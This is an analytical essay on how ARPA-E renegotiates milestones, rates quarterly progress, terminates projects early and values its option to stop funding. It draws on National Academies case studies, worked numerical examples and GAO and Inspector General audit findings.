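Suppose a team is developing a battery for electric cars. Its milestone for the fifth quarter is a cell that keeps 80 percent of its capacity after 300 charges, but the cell has kept only 60 percent. The team submits a report, then reviews its data with the program director and the contractors who help with technical questions.

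When a team misses a milestone, ARPA-E's technical staff try to find out what the team has learned rather than simply recording the miss, according to the National Academies. If the test equipment arrived two months late, the program director may postpone the milestone. If the team has found that its material always cracks before 300 charges, more time won't help, and the program director may lower the target to 200 charges or drop it. If a different binder might stop the cracking, the two sides can add a milestone for testing one.

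Success can lead to changes too. If the cell had kept 95 percent of its capacity, the program director might have decided that the 80 percent target was too easy and raised the later targets or brought them forward. A team that expects this has a reason to save a good result for the next quarter, though frequent contact makes that harder. In SWITCHES, the transistor program, the program director's staff had at least ten calls, visits, reviews or other contacts with each project every year. For a program director with 20 projects, that comes to about four contacts a week.

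The program director may also suggest changes to the team itself. In comparing ARPA-E with DARPA, the National Academies list two features of project management: suggesting new partners, staff and subcontractors, and changing one project's milestones because of another project's findings. Confidentiality limits how much a program director can explain about the reasons for these changes. Yet-Ming Chiang, who founded the battery company 24M, praised ARPA-E for protecting his company's information but sometimes wished the agency would tell him more about other teams.

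Smart Wires, which makes devices that control the flow of power on transmission lines, needed new milestones after a large partner that was designing the software left the project. ARPA-E met with the company and rewrote every milestone that involved the software. An ARPA-E contractor also presented the team with ways its product might fail in use, and the company made this exercise part of its own design process.

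All this takes up researchers' time. Joanna Aizenberg, who led a Harvard project on slippery coatings, valued ARPA-E's help in finding a market but told the National Academies that less paperwork and fewer meetings would have left more time for research.

### A flow battery that stopped flowing

24M changed course almost as soon as its project began. ARPA-E had rejected Chiang's idea in its 2009 open call, but in 2010 it gave the company $6.0 million under BEEST, its car battery program. An ordinary lithium-ion battery contains many thin layers of solid electrode. 24M proposed a cross between a lithium-ion battery and a fuel cell, which would suspend the active materials in a flowing slurry.

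Within three months 24M had concluded that its slurry was more useful stationary than flowing. The company's own cost analysis showed that a flow battery's price advantage shrinks as the slurry stores more energy, and 24M's slurry stored a lot. The company could instead use the slurry to make thick electrodes, which need less inactive material than many thin ones. It thought a battery with these electrodes would be easier to sell for grid storage than for cars.

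Chiang told his program director, David Danielson, who agreed to new milestones. The National Academies describe the change without giving milestone figures from before or after it, but the programs' targets give some idea of how much the aim changed. 24M later won more funding from GRIDS, the program on grid storage, where the cost target was less than half of BEEST's and weight hardly mattered.

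If ARPA-E had held 24M to its proposal, it would have paid for more than three years of work on a design the company no longer believed in. But the change left BEEST with one fewer of its ten attempts at a car battery, although Chiang thought the technology could still serve either market. For the next five years, 24M let many outsiders believe it was still developing a flow battery for cars. Chiang could be frank with Danielson because ARPA-E kept the change secret, but anyone else assessing the project would have assessed the flow battery instead of the one 24M was developing.

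Chiang's remarks on milestones also suggest that renegotiation can reward exaggeration. Everyone knows, he said, that a pitch to DARPA needs very aggressive milestones, and that once DARPA has decided to fund you, you negotiate to make sure you can meet them. If ARPA-E works the same way, an applicant who promises 300 watt-hours per kilogram and settles for 220 after selection may beat one who honestly promised 250. An expert program director may recognize the exaggeration, but the flexibility that rescued 24M also makes exaggerating less risky.

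Chiang nevertheless wanted ARPA-E to keep go/no-go milestones. He thought the pressure to produce results mattered more than the particular milestones, because 24M's path had changed so much.

Other projects in the National Academies' case studies changed for different reasons.

| Project | Award | Original aim | Revised aim | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24M | $6.0 million | A flow battery for cars | A battery with thick electrodes that do not flow, mainly for the grid | The company's own results and cost analysis |
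| Foro Energy | $9.1 million | Laser-assisted drilling through hard rock for geothermal wells | Closing down old wells first, with hard-rock drilling as a stretch goal | Feedback from potential customers |
| Harvard slippery coatings | $2.75 million | Coatings for oil pipelines and water systems | Coatings for refrigeration coils, and later for ship hulls | A six-month study of ten energy sectors that ARPA-E requested |
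| Smart Wires | $4.0 million | Power-control devices with a partner's software | The same devices, with new software milestones | The partner's departure |

Foro Energy's change is the hardest to judge. The company said that ARPA-E "pushed back" and asked for reasons before agreeing, and that Foro then met all its milestones. But some of those milestones were chosen to suit customers who wanted something easier than drilling through hard rock. The National Academies thought the main technical risk, combining the laser with a drill bit, was still unresolved, and called the achievement so far more evolutionary than revolutionary. The redirection had moved the project toward work that private customers were more willing to pay for, even though ARPA-E's purpose is to fund work they won't pay for. Foro argues that income from old wells would keep it in business long enough to attempt drilling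 through hard rock.

These cases are examples of redirection, but they can't be used to estimate how often it works, because the National Academies had classed all four projects as successes and let the teams review and approve the accounts. A case in which a program director redirected a team toward an approach that failed would be less likely to be included.

Teams can also be redirected for reasons unrelated to their results. In April 2026 the Department of Energy told Congress that it had reviewed 2,271 projects and intended to keep or modify 1,951 of them. *What Exactly Does "Rescoping" Mean* (Boyea, Daly and colleagues, 2026), written by three former department officials and an attorney, reports that the department had already asked some teams to change their awards to fit the administration's priorities, which might mean cutting work on solar power or community benefits. The list of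 projects to keep or modify includes ARPA-E awards, according to Clean Air Task Force's *Continued uncertainty* (2026), but it combines awards the department is keeping unchanged with ones it wants to modify. If a team loses its solar milestones, an outsider who doesn't know the reason can't tell whether a program director judged the technology a failure or the department no longer wanted solar research.

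### How often projects change

At least 45 percent of the projects in the National Academies' data had a milestone created or deleted after work began. This happened in fewer than one quarter per year, on average, for 28 percent of projects, and in at least one quarter per year for another 17 percent.

The true share is probably higher, because the administrative database registers only new and deleted milestones. If a program director lowers the invented battery team's target from 80 percent to 60, or postpones its due date, support staff may just edit the existing entry, and the project then counts as unchanged. The figure can therefore miss two of the most common ways to renegotiate a milestone.

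In their case study of SWITCHES, the National Academies also say that ARPA-E "rigorously documented and tracked" changes in milestones. Both statements can be true if the explanations are in individual project files, where they are of little use for comparing hundreds of projects.

Changes to schedules and budgets are easier to count. The average extension was half a year, which adds 17 to 25 percent to a project of two to three years. The average budget increase was $0.2 million, or about 9 percent of the average award. ARPA-E's electricity storage projects spent about $1 million of the agency's money per project per year, whereas $0.2 million over half a year is a rate of $0.4 million a year. Many extensions therefore probably gave a late team more time but little new money. The averages cover all projects, though, including those that ARPA-E cut short.

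### What the green, yellow and red ratings show

Each quarter the program director rates a project's technical progress, cost, schedule and overall performance. In 2015 ARPA-E added a rating for progress toward the market. Across all projects and quarters, 55 percent of the overall ratings were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. Only 9 percent of projects stayed green throughout, and 61 percent never had a red quarter.

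The National Academies also report how ratings changed from one quarter to the next.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

Overall, project ratings declined more often than they improved. Out of 100 quarterly ratings, about 55 were green, and 22 percent of those were followed by a worse rating. Counting all possible changes gives roughly 15 declines and 10 improvements. Projects tend to start well and then run into trouble, as one would expect of difficult research. The paper's conclusion that improvements were relatively more likely than declines is true of yellow projects, which had a 21 percent chance of turning green and an 8 percent chance of turning red, but not of projects overall.

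Suppose that a project's next rating depends only on its current one, and not on how long it has been there. A red project then has a 34 percent chance of leaving red each quarter, and a red spell lasts an average of

1 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 2.9 quarters.

Under this assumption, if a rule ended every project after two red quarters in a row, about a third of the projects it stopped would otherwise have left red in the next quarter, and 56 percent (1 − 0.66²) within two quarters. Another reason to avoid such a rule, given by the National Academies, is that a lead researcher's illness or family emergency can delay a project without casting doubt on the technology. Some projects in the Academies' data had several red quarters in a row and still ran to their planned end.

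The assumption can be checked against the other figures. If every project starts green and lasts 12 quarters, the table implies that 78 percent are green in the second quarter. In the third, the share is

0.78 × 0.78 + 0.21 × 0.21 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.65.

Continuing to the twelfth quarter gives the following results.

| | Calculated from the table | Recorded by ARPA-E |
|---|---|---|
| Green quarters | 57% | 55% |
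| Yellow quarters | 36% | 38% |
| Red quarters | 7% | 7% |
| Projects green throughout | 7% | 9% |
| Projects never red | 67% | 61% |

The match is close, given that real projects vary in length. But it doesn't test whether a project's chance of recovery stays the same however long it has been red, which is the part of the assumption that matters most for a stopping rule. Some projects probably have passing problems and others have fatal ones. Suppose that 60 percent of the projects that turn red have a 70 percent chance of leaving red status each quarter, and the other 40 percent have a 20 percent chance. The average chance of leaving across all red quarters is then 35 percent, almost the same as in ARPA-E's data, but the chance falls from 50 percent after the first red quarter to 24 percent after the fourth. In that case, a rule of ending projects after four red quarters in a row would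 make more sense than the simple calculation suggests.

The table probably also slightly overstates the chance of recovery, because projects that have ended get no further rating, and nearly all the projects that ARPA-E ended early were red in their last quarter. If the agency ended 10 of every 100 red projects before their next rating, and all 10 would have stayed red, the true chance of leaving red would be 31 percent instead of 34.

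A bigger difficulty is that the program director can change the milestones used to rate progress. When the program director lowers the battery team's target from 80 percent to 60, the team has met it, and its rating can improve although the battery is the same. A move from red to yellow may therefore reflect a better technology or an easier target. The National Academies found correlations between milestone changes and ratings but say it is difficult to determine whether the changes caused the ratings to move. To find out, researchers would need a comparison group and a precise record from ARPA-E of why it changed each milestone.

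### Whether intervention helps

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) is the most detailed study of these changes and draws on ARPA-E's internal data. It treats the program staff's powers as real options, meaning that staff may expand or shrink a project's budget or timeline, or abandon the project, once they know more. Kearney's doctoral thesis, *Essays on managing innovation* (2019), makes a similar argument from the agency's selection records and quarterly reviews.

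Goldstein and Kearney found that staff often modified projects, especially their timelines, and that these changes were more sensitive to poor performance than to strong performance. This may be partly because ARPA-E sets aside the full award at the start, so a program director can always take money away from a weak project but has to find extra money for a strong one. Program directors may also pay more attention to projects in trouble, since a team meeting its milestones doesn't obviously need help. ARPA-E seems to use its flexibility more to limit losses than to build on success, although it hopes for a few very large successes.

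They also found that projects with a reduced budget or shortened timeline were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. For example, a project that ARPA-E planned at $3 million and cut to $2 million would tend to produce less than one it planned at $2 million from the beginning.

This could mean that program directors had correctly identified the weaker projects, or that the cuts themselves caused the poor results. A team with a three-year plan may buy equipment and build prototypes for two years and expect to publish in the third, so ending the project after two years removes most of its visible results. A team that always had two years would have planned to publish sooner. The two explanations have opposite implications for how readily ARPA-E should make cuts.

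Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management, combined with a willingness to take risks at the start, can make mission-oriented research funding more productive. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how the agency uses the money it saves and whether the projects it cuts would have failed anyway. Correlations between project changes and results are not enough to test the argument, because program directors choose where to intervene. If they intervene more often in struggling projects, changes could be correlated with worse results even if they help.

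An invented example shows how misleading the correlation can be. Suppose a program has 100 troubled projects, which succeed 20 percent of the time if left alone, and 100 healthy ones, which succeed 60 percent of the time. Intervention raises either chance by 10 percentage points. The program director intervenes in 80 of the troubled projects and 20 of the healthy ones. The success rates are then

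(80 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.70) ÷ 100 = 38 percent with intervention and (20 × 0.20 + 80 × 0.60) ÷ 100 = 52 percent without it.

Intervention helps every project that gets it, yet those projects do 14 points worse. If program directors instead spend most of their time on favorites that would have done well anyway, useless advice will look valuable. Comparing projects with the same status rating would remove only some of the bias in either case, because a program director may know much more about a project than its rating shows.

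ARPA-E could learn more from an experiment, such as randomly assigning some teams to a full review every six months instead of every three, while letting them ask for help at any time. This would test only the effect of frequent reviews, not active management as a whole, but it would show whether Aizenberg's complaint about meetings has a measurable basis.

### When the program director leaves

If a project benefits from one expert's close attention, it should suffer when that expert leaves. Seventy percent of projects changed program directors, 49 percent less than once every two years and 21 percent at least that often. The average was 0.3 changes a year, or about one every three years, as the directors' three-year terms would suggest. The 63 electricity storage projects that ARPA-E funded through 2014 had 15 program directors between them, and nearly all the projects changed directors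 at least once.

The National Academies found no sign that changing program directors led to more early terminations or lower final ratings. Projects that changed directors were more likely to lead to a patent application.

The patent result probably doesn't mean that losing a director helps, because project extensions alone could produce the correlation. The analysis controls for a project's planned length but not its actual length. A project that ARPA-E extends from two and a half years to three and a half has an extra year in which its director might leave and its team might file a patent.

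If losing a director reduces the chance of a patent while the extra year raises it, the two effects partly cancel out, which could hide some of the harm. The final ratings are no more reliable, since a new director may renegotiate the milestones on arrival.

Still, a severe effect would probably have been visible. ARPA-E's contractors may help explain why none was, since they are supposed to pass a project's technical history from one director to the next. Foro Energy worked under three program directors and described the transitions as seamless. It also said its ARPA-E contractor was a "technical asset" throughout the project. Written milestones help too, because a new director can read what the team has promised.

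It is also possible that individual program directors matter less during a project than ARPA-E's model implies. Much of their influence may come earlier, when they choose the problem and the teams, and any competent successor might then be able to run the quarterly reviews. That would make the model easier to copy, because an agency would need outstanding judgment mainly at the start. However, the data are not enough to distinguish this explanation from the possibility that ARPA-E handles transitions well.

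## When projects are ended early, and what that is worth

If new milestones cannot save a project, the program director can recommend that ARPA-E end it. The agency can then move the money to better projects, which is supposed to help it fund risky research. Whether this works depends on how often ARPA-E ends projects and how well a missed milestone predicts failure.

### How ARPA-E stops a project

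Suppose ARPA-E has committed $3 million to a battery team that misses a go/no-go milestone early in its second year. A program director who sees no way for the team to recover rates the project red and recommends ending it. Physics Today describes termination as being at the program director's discretion, but the agency's director formally makes the decision. Program directors told the National Academies that they wanted to know the agency's director would trust them when they recommended ending a project.

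Federal rules for grants and cooperative agreements require the agency to send the team written notice of its reasons and the award's end date. The team can still charge the award for costs it properly took on before that date, including orders it cannot cancel, but generally not for new work. If the battery team has spent $1.2 million of ARPA-E's money and owes $0.1 million for equipment it cannot return, the agency recovers $1.7 million.

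When a project ends early, ARPA-E should be able to give the remaining money to another team without a deadline for spending it. The Department of Energy's budget request, the *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, proposes that ARPA-E's project funds "remain available until expended". A program director would therefore not need to continue a weak project just to use up the year's money.

The public learns little about any of this. The Department of Energy's *ARPA-E FY2014 Annual Report* (2015) quotes the law that requires the director to send Congress a yearly report "describing projects supported by ARPA-E". The quoted wording does not require a list of terminated projects or the reasons for ending them. The Department of Energy's *ARPA-E FY 2015 Annual Report* (2016) says that the number of projects in a program may change because of award negotiations and "ongoing program management".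 If a program shrinks from 12 projects to 11, a reader cannot tell whether negotiations failed or ARPA-E ended a failing project.

### How often it happens

The National Academies count 25 early terminations among "440 completed projects", or 5.7 percent. Of the 25, 22 had a red overall rating in their last quarter. The program director who recommends a termination also sets the rating, so a red rating is weaker evidence of technical failure than an independent rating would be.

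The number of completed projects is also doubtful. The same chapter reports that ARPA-E had started 471 projects by the end of 2015 and only 234 had finished. It does not reconcile these numbers with the 440. If the 25 terminations are among the 234 finished projects, the termination rate is 10.7 percent.

The 440 probably include projects that were still running, because fewer than 240 could have been complete when the National Academies' consultants began collecting data in January 2016. A total of 25 terminations is also plausible for that date, since the Congressional Research Service (2015) cited news reports in May 2015 that ARPA-E had canceled 21 projects.

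The share of projects from ARPA-E's early years that the agency eventually stopped was probably between 6 and 11 percent. The lower figure leaves out later terminations among projects that were still running. The higher one is probably too high, because stopped projects finish sooner than successful ones and so are overrepresented among finished projects. For example, if ARPA-E had started 100 three-year projects in 2014 and stopped five of them in 2015, those five would have been the only finished projects at the end of 2015, and the termination rate among finished projects would have been 100 percent.

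ARPA-E does not appear to have published a later count. In its fiscal 2027 request to Congress, the agency claims that strict milestones allow "rapid reprioritization of Agency funds towards only the most promising technologies", but it does not give the number of projects stopped. Any newer count would have to separate technical failures from political decisions, since the energy department as a whole canceled 345 projects in 2025, according to the EFI Foundation (2026).

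The direct savings from the 25 terminations were small. If those projects had average awards of $2.3 million and ARPA-E stopped them halfway, it recovered

25 × $2.3 million × 0.5 ≈ $29 million.

This would pay for about 12 more projects, but it is only about 3 percent of what 440 average awards would cost.

### What the right to stop is worth

The power to abandon a project is a real option, and its value depends on what the agency learns before it has to decide. Public agencies seldom calculate this value. Belz and Giga (2018) observe in *Of Mice or Men* that managers often fund projects in stages separated by milestones, but typically leave the stages out when they value a whole portfolio. Belz and Giga include the stages in a valuation of NASA projects.

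A simple example shows how the calculation works. Suppose a project costs $3 million and has a 10 percent chance of producing something worth $40 million. Otherwise it produces nothing. If the agency commits all the money at the start, the project is worth an average of

0.10 × $40 million − $3 million = +$1.0 million.

Now suppose the agency spends $1 million first and pays the other $2 million only if the team meets a milestone. A "good" project is one that would succeed with full funding, and a "bad" project is one that would not. The table covers 100 such projects, 10 of them good. With an informative milestone, 90 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones pass. With a weak milestone, 60 percent of good projects and 50 percent of bad ones pass.

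| | Full commitment | Stop after missing an informative milestone | Stop after missing a weak milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good projects that continue | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Bad projects that continue | 90 | 27 | 45 |
| Total spending | $300 million | $172 million | $202 million |
| Value of the successes | $400 million | $360 million | $240 million |
| Net value per project | +$1.0 million | +$1.9 million | +$0.4 million |

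With the informative milestone, the agency saves $128 million and loses one success worth $40 million. With the weak milestone, it saves $98 million but loses four successes worth $160 million in total, so it would have done better to promise every team the full amount.

An agency does not have to end a project because it missed a weak milestone, though. After a miss, continuing costs $2 million and could produce $40 million, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 5 percent. One of the 64 projects that miss the informative milestone is good (1.6 percent), as are four of the 49 that miss the weak one (8.2 percent). A program director who is free to choose would therefore stop projects that miss the informative milestone, continue those that miss the weak one, and never do worse than full commitment. A rule that automatically ended every project that missed the weak milestone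 would lose $0.6 million per project compared with full commitment.

With these costs and payoffs, stopping after a miss makes sense only if good projects miss the milestone less than about half as often as bad ones. This condition is easy to overlook when a milestone is precise. A team can measure a battery's capacity to within 1 percent, but if good and bad designs both tend to fall short in the first year, the measurement is little help in deciding which ones to stop. The National Academies cite the economist Bengt Holmström for the related view that measures of innovation are noisy and that decisions should respond less strongly to them.

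Flexibility helps only with uncertainty that clears up before the last decision, so the following two claims are compatible. Azoulay and colleagues cite Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck for the advice that managers should preserve more flexibility when payoffs are more uncertain. The National Academies cite Arnd Huchzermeier and Christoph Loch (2001) for the finding that uncertainty can reduce the value of the options in a research project.

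For example, suppose a success might be worth $80 million or nothing, with equal chances, depending on the price of oil. The average is still $40 million. If the agency finds out the price only after the project ends, no stopping decision can use the information, and the project with the informative milestone is still worth $1.9 million. If the agency finds out before it makes the second payment, it can stop every project when the price is bad. The average value per project rises to

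0.5 × (0.09 × $80 million − 0.36 × $2 million) − $1 million ≈ $2.2 million.

When ARPA-E makes its last decision, the technology may still be decades from the market, so most of the uncertainty about buyers and prices remains. Flexibility can also lose its value through a weak milestone, because the right to stop is worth nothing if the available evidence is too noisy to ever change the decision.

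The example also leaves out the papers and patents lost when a project is stopped. Goldstein and Kearney found lower output among shortened and reduced projects, which may be partly a result of the cuts themselves. But stopping 64 of the 100 projects gains $88 million, so the lost output would have to be worth about $1.4 million per stopped project to cancel the benefit of an informative milestone.

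### Why ARPA-E stops so few projects

In the example, an informative milestone stops 64 percent of projects, while ARPA-E stopped perhaps 6 to 11 percent. The example's numbers are invented, so this doesn't prove that the agency was too lenient, but there are other reasons to suspect it was. In Goldstein and Kearney's study of project selection, a quarter of the 165 finished projects had produced no publication, patent application or market engagement by the study's early date. That is a larger share than ARPA-E is likely to have stopped.

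Red ratings support the same conclusion. Thirty-nine percent of projects were rated red in at least one quarter. That is about 172 projects if the National Academies' percentage applies to the 440, or 91 if it applies to the 234 that had finished. ARPA-E terminated only 22 projects while they were rated red, roughly an eighth to a quarter of those that ever received that rating.

Some of this leniency could be sensible. If a success were worth $200 million instead of $40 million, a project that had missed the informative milestone would still be worth continuing, because its 1.6 percent chance of success would be worth $3.1 million and finishing it would cost only $2 million. An ARPA-E success might well be worth $200 million to the public. But nobody can estimate the value of an unfinished technology precisely, so a program director who wants to continue a project can always justify it by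 assuming a larger market.

Letting a failing project run to its planned end can also be sensible. Suppose the team misses the same milestone after spending $2.5 million of its $3 million. The remaining chance of success is worth about $0.6 million and finishing costs $0.5 million, so the agency should continue, although it should have stopped the same project after $1 million, when finishing would have cost $2 million. A program director who notices trouble in the last few months might also let the project finish to avoid the paperwork and the argument. Either way, the project doesn't count as an early termination. According to the National Academies, some full-term projects ended red, though a much smaller share than among the terminated ones.

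Renegotiation lowers the count too, because a team that misses its target and receives an easier one has not failed its new milestone. Program staff can also shorten a project or cut its budget without ending it immediately. Termination is only the most visible way that ARPA-E withdraws support, so a low termination rate could go with fairly strict management. However, Azoulay and colleagues report that ARPA-E was more likely to expand a project's budget and length than to cut them.

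The less comfortable explanation is that program directors don't like stopping projects they chose. Ending one means admitting a mistake, disappointing a team they have worked with every quarter, and giving up the chance of a late success. A replacement who had no part in choosing the project should find this easier, so if attachment were the main obstacle, projects that changed program directors should have ended early more often. The National Academies found no sign of this, but with only 25 terminations they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

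An agency can guard against this reluctance by involving someone else in the decision. The Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, another part of the energy department, funds much larger projects in phases. GAO, the federal audit agency, reports that the demonstrations office used independent assessments at key points to reduce organizational biases. The demonstrations office lost all of its independent assessors, along with most of its other staff, in the first half of 2025. At ARPA-E, the director must approve terminations, which provides some independence. But this checks decisions to stop more than decisions to continue, because the director has nothing to approve if a program director never recommends stopping a project.

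### Whether the threat of termination discourages bold research

The calculation so far assumes that teams do the same research whatever the stopping rule. The economist Gustavo Manso (2011) argued that the rule affects which research they do. According to the National Academies' summary of his work, short-term rewards and strict termination suit "exploitation", which means improving a known technology. "Exploration", which means searching for a new approach, needs tolerance of failure and a long time horizon, because early failures are a normal part of it.

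To see why, suppose a battery team can choose between a safe method that meets the first-year milestone 90 percent of the time and a bold method that meets it 30 percent of the time. Funding lasts three years, but a miss ends it after the first. The team can expect

Expected funding is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 years with the safe method and 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 years with the bold one.

If the agency can end a project early, a researcher who has to pay staff may choose a safe method even when a bolder one has a better chance of a large success. If the agency guaranteed all three years of funding, the choice of method would not affect the team's funding.

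The agency could still come out ahead. Return to the $3 million project, which was worth $1.0 million with full commitment and $1.9 million with an informative milestone. Suppose the threat of termination leads some teams to switch to a safe project worth only $0.2 million more than it costs. The stopping rule is still better than full commitment unless the share of teams that switch is above

(1.88 − 1.0) ÷ (1.88 − 0.2) ≈ 0.52.

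If a milestone is weak, a strict rule for ending projects that miss it does harm even if no team becomes more cautious. How much Manso's argument counts against ARPA-E therefore depends partly on the quality of its milestones and partly on how many teams become more cautious, and nobody has measured either.

The best-known evidence for tolerating failure comes from biomedical research. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, with similarly qualified scientists on NIH grants. The institute funds "people, not projects", tolerates early failure and lets scientists change direction, whereas NIH grantees propose specific aims and have to win renewals. They reported that the Howard Hughes scientists published more high-impact papers.

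This is evidence for the whole package that Howard Hughes offers, including its tolerance of failure. Freedom to choose a new problem could explain the difference by itself. The institute may also have recognized promise that scientists' past records don't show, although the researchers tried to allow for differences in earlier success. NIH rarely stops a grant halfway because an experiment failed, and its grantees mostly fear losing the next grant. The study therefore didn't test the effect of a milestone after the first year, when an agency can still move most of the money to another team.

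The National Academies also tell a story about Thomas Edison, whose team had run more than 9,000 experiments on nickel-iron batteries without success. When a friend called this a waste, Edison replied that he now knew "several thousand things that won't work". The story is a better argument for tolerating failed experiments than for continuing failed projects. A team can fail at hundreds of experiments and still meet a year-end milestone, and a milestone can require ruling something out.

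Azoulay and colleagues defend the ARPA model against Manso's argument. They say the program director does most of the exploring, by looking for a neglected problem, setting ambitious targets and selecting uncertain projects. The program director has the tolerance for failure that Manso thinks exploration needs, so the team needs less of it. ARPA-E accepts more risk when it chooses projects, then limits that risk by cutting the ones that perform badly.

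This answers part of the objection. A program director can fund a team because its method is bold, and can write the milestones around that method so that the team can't quietly switch to a safer one. But the team still decides what to propose and which experiments to run, and it knows more than the program director about which are likely to fail. Researchers with unusual ideas may also choose not to apply if they expect to lose their funding after one bad year.

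DARPA's history gives some reason to worry that go/no-go reviews reduce academic participation. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the share of DARPA's funding that went to academic researchers fell by half during Tony Tether's years as director, when the agency put more emphasis on these reviews, while its total funding stayed constant. Academics may have disliked the milestones, or DARPA may have lost interest in academic work. Tether also moved the agency toward applied military research, which would have favored companies whatever the rules for ending projects.

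ARPA-E rarely terminates projects, so the threat of termination is milder than its formal powers suggest. A team has less reason to avoid risky work if it knows that 90 percent or more of projects survive and that its program director will probably renegotiate a missed milestone. The same leniency limits how much risk the agency can remove by stopping projects. ARPA-E can't fully encourage risky work and fully use termination to limit risk, at least if it treats all its projects alike.

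ARPA-E might do better by varying how strictly it enforces milestones. The National Academies describe the agency as partly "ambidextrous" because some of its projects explore new approaches while others get more out of known ones. A team scaling up a battery that already works should know what its next prototype has to achieve, so missing that target is a good reason to end the project. When a team is testing an unfamiliar chemistry, the first miss may be weak evidence that the idea is unsound. ARPA-E could promise that team a second year unless it finds evidence that the chemistry cannot work, and save the go/no-go milestone for an experiment whose result would change the decision.

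## What government auditors found in ARPA-E's award management

ARPA-E program directors spend public money on personal judgment when they continue a failing project or fund a proposal that reviewers disliked. Two government auditors check how the agency handles that money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and often takes up its members' questions, and the Inspector General is the energy department's own independent auditor. Both can compare a company's claims with its receipts, and ARPA-E's conduct with its written rules. They have much less evidence for judging technical decisions, such as whether a battery chemistry deserved a third year of funding.

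### No written rule for stopping a project

The DOE Office of Inspector General began examining ARPA-E's safeguards while the agency was rushing to award its $400 million of stimulus money by September 30, 2010. For its report, *The Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2011), the office checked 47 applications from the first four funding announcements and visited three award recipients.

The auditors found that ARPA-E had suitable selection criteria and applied them. But it had no written policy on how staff should verify go/no-go milestones, on what basis they should continue or end a project, or who had the authority to decide. About 30 percent of the awards had been running for a year or more. ARPA-E replied that staff verified milestones at the quarterly reviews. The auditors still wanted a written procedure, because program directors serve short terms and might otherwise apply different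 standards.

The auditors also questioned $280,387 of recipients' costs as improper or unsupported. Most of this, $239,497, was overhead that one small company had charged at an affiliated firm's rate. The rate could have been correct, but nobody independent had reviewed it. The other $40,890 included meetings with bankers and a fee to appear on local television. ARPA-E's contracting officer later accepted all of it except $1,701 for meals, reasoning that the rest helped bring technology to market.

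The officer gave this ruling orally, after the auditors had raised the matter. A department procurement official told the auditors that such an exception should be in writing before the recipient spends the money. The sum was small, but the same principle applies to technical decisions, because it is hard to tell whether a reason guided a decision or somebody thought of it afterward.

The auditors made five recommendations, including that ARPA-E finish its policies on monitoring and termination. ARPA-E agreed and said it had drafted a termination policy. It objected to the auditors' questioning of overhead, which it thought wrongly implied that it had broken the department's rules.

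### Whether winners could have raised private money

GAO's *Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Could Benefit from Information on Applicants' Prior Funding* (2012) examines whether ARPA-E was paying for research that investors would have funded anyway. It covers the agency's first three funding rounds, in which 121 of 4,788 applicants won awards. GAO searched a commercial database of venture capital deals and found that 18 winners had received private investment before their awards. It interviewed those 18, a varied group of 13 winners that included some of the 18, and 22 applicants that ARPA-E would have funded if its budget had been larger.

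GAO concluded that private investors alone probably could not have funded most of the projects. Of the 121 projects, 91 relied on ideas that nobody had demonstrated in a laboratory, and venture capital firms said they generally avoided unproven technology. One firm said the industry preferred products it could sell in less than three years, and 12 of the 13 winners expected to need at least that long.

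The near-miss applicants are the closest thing GAO had to a comparison group. Two of the 22 later obtained venture capital for very similar work, but only five had sought private funding, so the low total isn't strong evidence that private money was unavailable. Two out of five is a much higher success rate, although those five may have applied because they had unusually good prospects. GAO also searched the database for 11 other near-miss applicants, who had not agreed to interviews, and found no venture capital.

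Applicants often said little about why private investors would not fund their projects. In the first two rounds, they had to name private investors only if they thought the investment was related to the project. From the third round, they also had to explain why investors would not pay for it. Four of the 18 companies with earlier investment applied in that round. Two described what ARPA-E's money would add but not why investors had refused, and one wrote only that the research was too risky for its investors. The fourth explained which research its investors would and would not fund, and enclosed a letter from them.

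This information matters to a program director because it can change what the agency pays for. One team asked for nearly $5 million to demonstrate a grid storage technology near full scale. ARPA-E gave it $750,000 for smaller tests because private investors could probably pay for the demonstration. In the three rounds, the agency cut 31 requests by at least 5 percent each, saving $59 million.

GAO recommended that ARPA-E give applicants a sample answer, ask for letters from investors, and check applications against a venture capital database. About ten weeks later, ARPA-E wrote that it had adopted all three measures, and GAO closed the recommendations as implemented.

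The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee held a hearing on the 2011 and 2012 audits in January 2012, titled *A Review of the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2012). The committee's majority staff drew a harsher conclusion from GAO's working papers. Their report said that 12 of the 18 companies planned to use ARPA-E's money to advance or speed up work that investors had already funded (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, 2012). The staff also found that GAO had missed five other companies with earlier private investment.

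One company had written in its application that the award would let it move its schedule forward to 2011, from late 2012 or early 2013. The staff counted this kind of case as overlap. If the company would have built the same product with private money, the public paid only for the earlier date, and whether that was wasteful depends on what a year or two is worth. The public got more than speed if the award also paid for a riskier version that investors had refused to fund. Most of the 18 companies told GAO that their investors had balked at the added risk, but they had an obvious interest in saying so.

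### A misunderstanding over cost sharing

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management of Selected Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Projects* (2014) covers eight recipients in Massachusetts and California. The auditors reviewed $21 million of the recipients' costs and called ARPA-E's project controls "generally effective". Program directors had made the required site visits every other quarter, and ARPA-E had ended one of the projects after it missed its milestones. Two recipients lacked the independent audits that federal rules required.

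One of those two also accounted for all of the $547,000 in costs that the auditors questioned. The company had a $6.6 million award and had agreed to contribute 20 percent of the project's cost in cash. Five senior employees accepted below-market salaries, and the company began counting the difference as part of its contribution. With related benefits and overhead, this came to about $424,000. Other overhead charges made up the rest.

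The company's accountant had asked one of ARPA-E's support contractors about the plan. After several emails and a telephone call, the accountant wrote back that he or she believed ARPA-E would allow it. The contractor never told the contracting officer, who therefore never approved it. ARPA-E then paid the claims, even though the company had labeled them clearly.

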